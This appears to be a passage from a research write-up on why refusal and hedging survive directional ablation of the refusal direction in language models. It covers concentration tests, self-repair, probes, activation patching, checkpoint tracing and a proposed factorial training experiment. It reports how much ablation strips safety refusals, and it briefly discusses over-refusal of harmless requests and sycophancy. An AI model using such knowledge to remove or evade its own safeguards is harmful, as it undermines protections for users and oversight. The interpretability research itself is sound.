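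| Probing and patching | Harm stays readable, and copying it into another request makes the model less helpful | Copying the activity of a few components switches caution on | Copying the subject adds disclaimers but the model helps as much as before |
| Origin | The responsible components already respond to harm in the base model | The components take on this role in post-training | The base model already writes such disclaimers when it continues ordinary text |
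| Factorial experiment | Caution rises with size mainly in models pretrained on safety text | Caution rises with size whatever the corpus | Disclaimers rise with size if the corpus contains them, and help does not fall |

More than one explanation can be true at once. Components that escaped the edit might produce warnings by reading a representation of harm that the model learned in pretraining. The concentration test would then point to leftover circuitry and the origin test partly to pretraining, so no single row of the table is enough to identify the cause.

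### Concentration

Suppose an ablated model still has a refusal score of 5 on some prompts. If 100 components each add 0.05 to the score, disabling ten of them leaves 4.5. If one leftover component supplies all 5, disabling it leaves 0. A concentration curve plots the remaining score against the number of components disabled, starting with the most important. The curve falls steadily in the first case and drops to 0 after one component in the second.

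Disabling any component disturbs the model, and a large enough disturbance can change a reply whatever the component does. The control is therefore to disable random components that write vectors of about the same length to the residual stream. A fall in caution is specific only if it is larger than the fall these random components cause. The result of each random draw matters as well as the average, because models with the same average can respond differently to individual draws. Disabling ten random components removes 0.5 of the caution score on average in both models above. In the spread-out model, every draw of ten removes 0.5, while in the other model nine draws in ten remove nothing and the tenth removes all the caution.

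*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) has the clearest use of this control on refusal, in an unedited Qwen2.5 7B. The study treated the first half of the model as a network of 260,956 connections between components and looked for those that build up the refusal direction. A set of 699 connections, or 0.27%, recovered nearly 99% of the signal along that direction.

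The comparison with random connections used a larger set, the 3,000 highest-ranked connections. Setting these to the values they have when the refusal direction is absent lowered the average log-odds of a refusal from 4.94 to −9.73, a drop in probability from 99% to less than 0.01%. Doing the same to three random sets left the log-odds between 4.55 and 4.70.

The same method produced a different result for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For one sycophancy direction, the smallest connected set that passed the researchers' threshold had 16,451 connections. For another, none of the connected sets they tried passed, and the largest had 14,656. Because the method can detect both distributed and concentrated mechanisms, its finding that refusal is concentrated is more convincing. But that finding describes the mechanism in an intact model, and directional ablation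 would disable most of that mechanism. The caution that survives could be organised differently.

Other studies suggest that different refusals share much of their circuitry. For each of five kinds of harm, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) identifies the 20% of Llama 3.1 8B's MLP output channels most strongly linked to refusal. The average overlap between two of these sets (shared channels divided by all channels in either set) is 0.571. Two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.2² / (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2²), or about 0.11. If an edit missed part of this shared circuitry, caution should return on many subjects at once. The overlap is little evidence of how concentrated refusal is, though, because the size of the sets was fixed in advance.

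The attention heads involved in refusal are in different layers in different model families. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, disabling the five heads most closely tied to a shared refusal direction weakened the signal along that direction more than disabling random heads did. The heads most closely tied to it were in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen, but spread from the early to the middle layers in Gemma. Experiments that compare how concentrated refusal is in models of different sizes should therefore use models from one family.

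Tests that change one component at a time are harder to interpret. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) paired refused prompts with answered ones and copied the output of a single attention head from the answered prompt into the refused one. The most influential heads reversed 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests. None of the 15 heads tested reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. The paper concludes that refusal depends on circuits spread over many layers.

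That inference is plausible, but leftover circuitry could give the same result if two strong components were each enough to cause a refusal. Counting reversals also misses components that weaken a refusal without reversing it. Zero reversals in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. A better test would measure the score itself and disable components both individually and in groups.

Siu and colleagues came closer to testing whether one missed component can sustain refusal. They deleted the refusal direction from the outputs of many components, then repeated the edit while sparing one component at a time. In all four of their models, sparing a single component hardly reduced the attack success rate. This counts against the simplest version of the leftover-circuitry view, in which an editor overlooks one component that writes along the deleted direction. It doesn't rule out several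 spared components acting together, or a mechanism that uses another direction.

None of these experiments tested which components cause the refusals that remain after a full ablation. Joad and colleagues found that after they deleted a direction for safety refusals, models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests in categories such as incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. These refusals would be convenient to test because they are common and the prompts are harmless. If the concentration test can't identify the cause of refusals like these, it is unlikely to identify the cause of warnings, which are harder to score.

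### Measuring self-repair

To measure self-repair, a researcher disables the same component in two runs. In the first, the researcher freezes the later layers, so they add exactly what they added before the component was disabled. In the second, the later layers can change their output. If the refusal score falls by 3.0 with the later layers frozen and by 1.2 with them unfrozen, those layers restored 1.8, or 60% of the loss.

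The score should come from the model's output, such as the log-odds of a refusal. The activation along the refusal direction wouldn't work as a score in an ablated model, because the edit keeps it at zero.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* uses much the same subtraction, comparing the change in the model's output with the change in a head's direct contribution. It found self-repair even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP components after them. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the whole vector. If removing a component shortens the vector, the rescaling enlarges everything that is left. The frozen run should therefore keep the original scaling too, because otherwise the effect of rescaling could be mistaken for a backup mechanism.

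The 60% is also a net figure. Some later layers normally pass the refusal signal on, so letting them respond makes the fall larger. If these layers deepen the fall by 0.7 and others restore 2.5, the net repair is still 1.8. Measuring one later layer at a time would separate the two effects. This should be practical, since McGrath and colleagues found that disabling one layer usually affects only a few later ones.

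A more basic difficulty is that a deletion can't show whether a later component switched on in response or had been pushing against the signal all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like self-repair is usually the latter. They studied how four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Instead of only deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer and found that its contribution followed a straight line:

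contribution = a + γλ

Suppose a is 1 and γ is −2. The component contributes −1 when the signal is normal, which works against the answer, and +1 when the signal is gone. A researcher who compared only these two points would see a gain of 2 and might conclude that a dormant backup had activated. A real switch could have the same endpoints if it stayed at −1 until the signal had nearly vanished and then jumped to +1. Measuring at half strength would distinguish the two, since a linear response would be 0 there while a switch would still be at −1.

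Of the 81 later components the signal could reach, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variation depending on the model. The base versions of the models responded the same way, so this kind of compensation doesn't require post-training.

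Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output favours or suppresses words for truth and falsehood, and did not test refusal in these models, but their method would transfer well. A researcher could weaken the refusal signal in steps in several sizes of one model family and measure caution at each step. If larger models simply contain stronger opposing components, caution should recover smoothly as the signal weakens. If a backup mechanism switches on, the curve of caution against signal strength would bend.

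### What survives an edit and what the model uses

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each coordinate by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Researchers can run a probe on an ablated model to check whether knowledge of harm survived, but the result can mislead them whether the probe succeeds or fails.

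A failed linear probe reveals little about what information a model retains after ablation. Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that if two classes have the same average activation, no linear classifier can do better on the usual training objectives than one that ignores the activations and guesses from how common each class is. The reverse also holds. Directional ablation makes the two averages equal at the place where the refusal direction was calculated, so a linear probe trained on the same prompts must fail there even if the model still encodes the difference between the classes.

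Information can survive in a form that linear probes can't detect. Suppose harmful requests give the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and harmless ones give (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both classes average (0, 0), but the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one. An MLP in a later layer can approximate this product and write the result along a new direction, where a linear probe would detect it again. Later erasure methods also match the classes' variances and correlations, which would remove the difference in this example, but more complicated differences can remain.

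Probe results also depend on how the requests are labeled. If weapons and fraud lie on opposite sides of the common average, as in the earlier toy example, a probe for harm in general would fail even though a probe for weapons would succeed. A useful survey of an ablated model would therefore use separate probes for several kinds of harm, trained at every layer on harmful and harmless requests about the same subjects.

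A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Researchers can test whether the model uses it with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. In the earlier example, a nurse and a would-be poisoner ask about the same drug. A researcher could run the ablated model on both requests, then repeat the nurse's request with some of the activations from the poisoner's. Patching in this direction can only make the model more cautious, so the experiment needn't produce anything dangerous.

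Suppose the model's caution scores 1 for the nurse and 4 for the poisoner, and patching raises the nurse's score to 3.1. The copied activations then account for (3.1 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 70%, of the difference. If the nurse also gets less detail, the model is using a representation of harm to withhold help, which is consistent with both the pretraining and leftover-circuitry views. If the reply only gains a disclaimer, the stylistic view fits better.

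In a related test on the intact Qwen model, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled the 3,000 selected connections, then restored only the component of the activations along the refusal direction. This raised the log-odds from −9.73 to 4.10, recovering 94.2% of the loss, so the selected connections in that model influence refusal almost entirely through one direction. For sycophancy, replacing only the component along one such direction explained less than a third of the natural difference in behaviour, which shows that a direction that can control a behaviour isn't necessarily the main one the model uses to produce it.

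Patching needs a random control for the same reason that disabling components does. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) includes a test on 13 selected cases in which the refusal signal started low and an intervention meant to restore refusal had failed. Adding the missing amount along the refusal direction restored refusal in 11 of them, while an equally large push in a random direction restored it in one.

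Warnings are harder to measure than most refusals because they can appear anywhere in a reply. According to *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a common shortcut for estimating the effects of patching works well when the outcome is a single token but struggles with refusals that span many tokens. Comparing two replies word by word also becomes meaningless once they diverge. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu dealt with this by giving both versions of the model the same partial reply and comparing which token each predicted next. A study of hedging could similarly supply the same opening sentences in every run and measure how likely the next sentence is to begin a warning.

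### Following the mechanism back through training

If these tests identify the components behind the remaining caution, a researcher can examine the same components at earlier points in training, because post-training normally changes a model's weights but leaves its layers and attention heads in place. This requires the developer to publish intermediate copies of the model, called checkpoints. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for the post-training examples behind unwanted behaviour, notes that OLMo 3 comes with its intermediate checkpoints and full training data.

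At each checkpoint, the researcher would test whether the components already respond to harm and whether disabling them makes the model write fewer warnings. Base models need prompts they can continue, such as the start of a web page about a dangerous chemical. If disabling the components removes warnings from these continuations too, the mechanism predates post-training.

Zhao and colleagues propose following their harmfulness representation through post-training, and Reblitz-Richardson followed moral and refusal directions through OLMo 3's pretraining. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces another behaviour from pretraining to post-training in the same model family. An experiment is still needed that starts with what survives ablation and traces it back through training.

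Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared the effect of ablation at different stages of training, using five published versions of OLMo 2 1B and 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and deleting its refusal direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example dialogues, it refused nearly every prompt, and deleting the direction removed some of these refusals. Deleting it after the later stages of post-training removed many more, although the direction itself had hardly changed.

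Du and colleagues found a similar contrast. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained only with supervised fine-tuning refused 99% of harmful prompts, and still refused 79% after they deleted its own refusal direction. In the finished chat model, the same edit removed nearly all refusals. The two models differed in training data as well as training stages, and Labunets likewise warns that the OLMo versions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one stage. Still, both studies suggest that how much refusal survives can change a great deal after pretraining, so a test of where the surviving refusal comes from needs checkpoints from both pretraining and post-training.

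Labunets also offers an explanation of how post-training could create a single refusal direction. When nearly all the example refusals open with the same word, every example pushes the model's activations in nearly the same way. A measure called stable rank describes how far such pushes spread over different directions. For the opening words themselves, it is

stable rank = 1 / (share of examples with the most common opening word)

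The effective number of opening words is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and 4 if four opening words are equally common. To test whether varied openings make refusal harder to remove, Labunets trained copies of the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. The copies were compared once each refused about 60% of the questions. The more varied the openings, the less refusal the edit removed. All the copies had the same pretraining, so the difference came entirely from later training.

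New components can use old information, and another kind of patching could detect this. Du and colleagues recorded activations that carry factual knowledge in base models and copied them into the post-trained versions, which could nearly always use them. Copying in the other direction often failed. A researcher could do the same with harm by recording the base model's activations on a dangerous request and copying them into the ablated chat model while it processes a harmless one.

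If copying the base model's activations into the chat model makes it cautious, the chat model's surviving circuitry can use a representation from pretraining. If that same circuitry has no effect on warnings in the base model, the distributed-representation and leftover-circuitry explanations are both partly right. If copying the activations has no effect, the result is less clear, because post-training may have changed how the model represents harm so that the old format no longer works.

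### A factorial experiment

Tests on existing models can trace a mechanism, but they can't show whether safety text in the training corpus made it grow with model size. To find out, researchers would have to train models in a factorial design, varying corpus and size independently. The studies that ablated safety-pretrained models each varied the corpus at only one size.

The simplest version of the experiment would train models of at least five sizes on each of two corpora, one with safety text and one in which neutral text of the same length replaces it. Five is the fewest sizes at which a steady trend could pass the exact test applied earlier to the Qwen3.5 series. With five sizes, all ten models would get the same post-training, including the same variety of opening words in the example refusals, and the same edit, prompts and judge.

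Suppose hedging after ablation rises from 5% in the smallest model to 45% in the largest when the pretraining corpus includes safety text, and from 5% to 10% when it doesn't. The 35-point difference between these increases would strongly support the pretraining view, because leftover circuitry that doesn't come from pretraining should produce about the same increase with or without safety text.

Deleting safety text also deletes most of the disclaimers a model could imitate, so a drop in hedging could also fit the stylistic view. A third corpus that keeps the information about what is dangerous and why but drops the stock warnings would help. If hedging falls as much with this corpus as with the neutral one, the models had probably been copying the wording of the warnings.

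Experiments should compare three versions of each model: unmodified, ablated, and edited along a random direction. The unmodified version shows how much the model hedged before any edit. The random edit shows how much the replies change under any disturbance as large as the ablation, so the two edits must be the same size. Suppose an activation has length 32 in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Its component along a random direction is typically about 32/√1024, or 1, while its component along the refusal direction might be 8. Deleting the random component would then change the activation only an eighth as much as the ablation does, so the control needs a change of 8 along the random direction.

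Damage from the edit can also differ between models. When Siu and colleagues deleted the refusal direction from the output of every component before a chosen layer, scores on the MMLU exam fell by less than 2 points in three models and by 22.4 points in Phi-4 Mini. The experiment therefore needs the harmless comparison questions described earlier to distinguish lost ability from restraint.

The judge has to score the form of a reply separately from the help it gives. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that deleting one component of the refusal direction at a late layer of Gemma 2 9B reduced formal refusals from 100% to 75% of replies to harmful prompts. Another 15% of replies changed the subject or the framing without refusing, and 10% did neither. A judge that counts only formal refusals would report a 25-point drop, but the share of replies that withheld help might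 have fallen by only 10 points.

A claim about model size extends to models that nobody has trained yet, so more prompts can't take the place of more models. Extra prompts only make the estimate for one model more precise. Suppose that chance in training and in the edit makes hedging rates vary among models of the same size and corpus, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For a model that hedges half the time, testing 100 prompts adds a sampling error of 5 points, for a total error of √(10² + 5²), or 11.2 points. Testing 2,500 prompts cuts the sampling error to 1 point, but the total is still 10.0. Averaging four models with 100 prompts each cuts the total to 5.6.

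Training the smaller models a second time, from a different random starting point, would help estimate this variation with little extra computation. If the five sizes are 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and all train on the same number of tokens, the computation needed is roughly proportional to size. The largest model then accounts for just over half of the computation in each series, and repeating the three smallest would add only about 23%.
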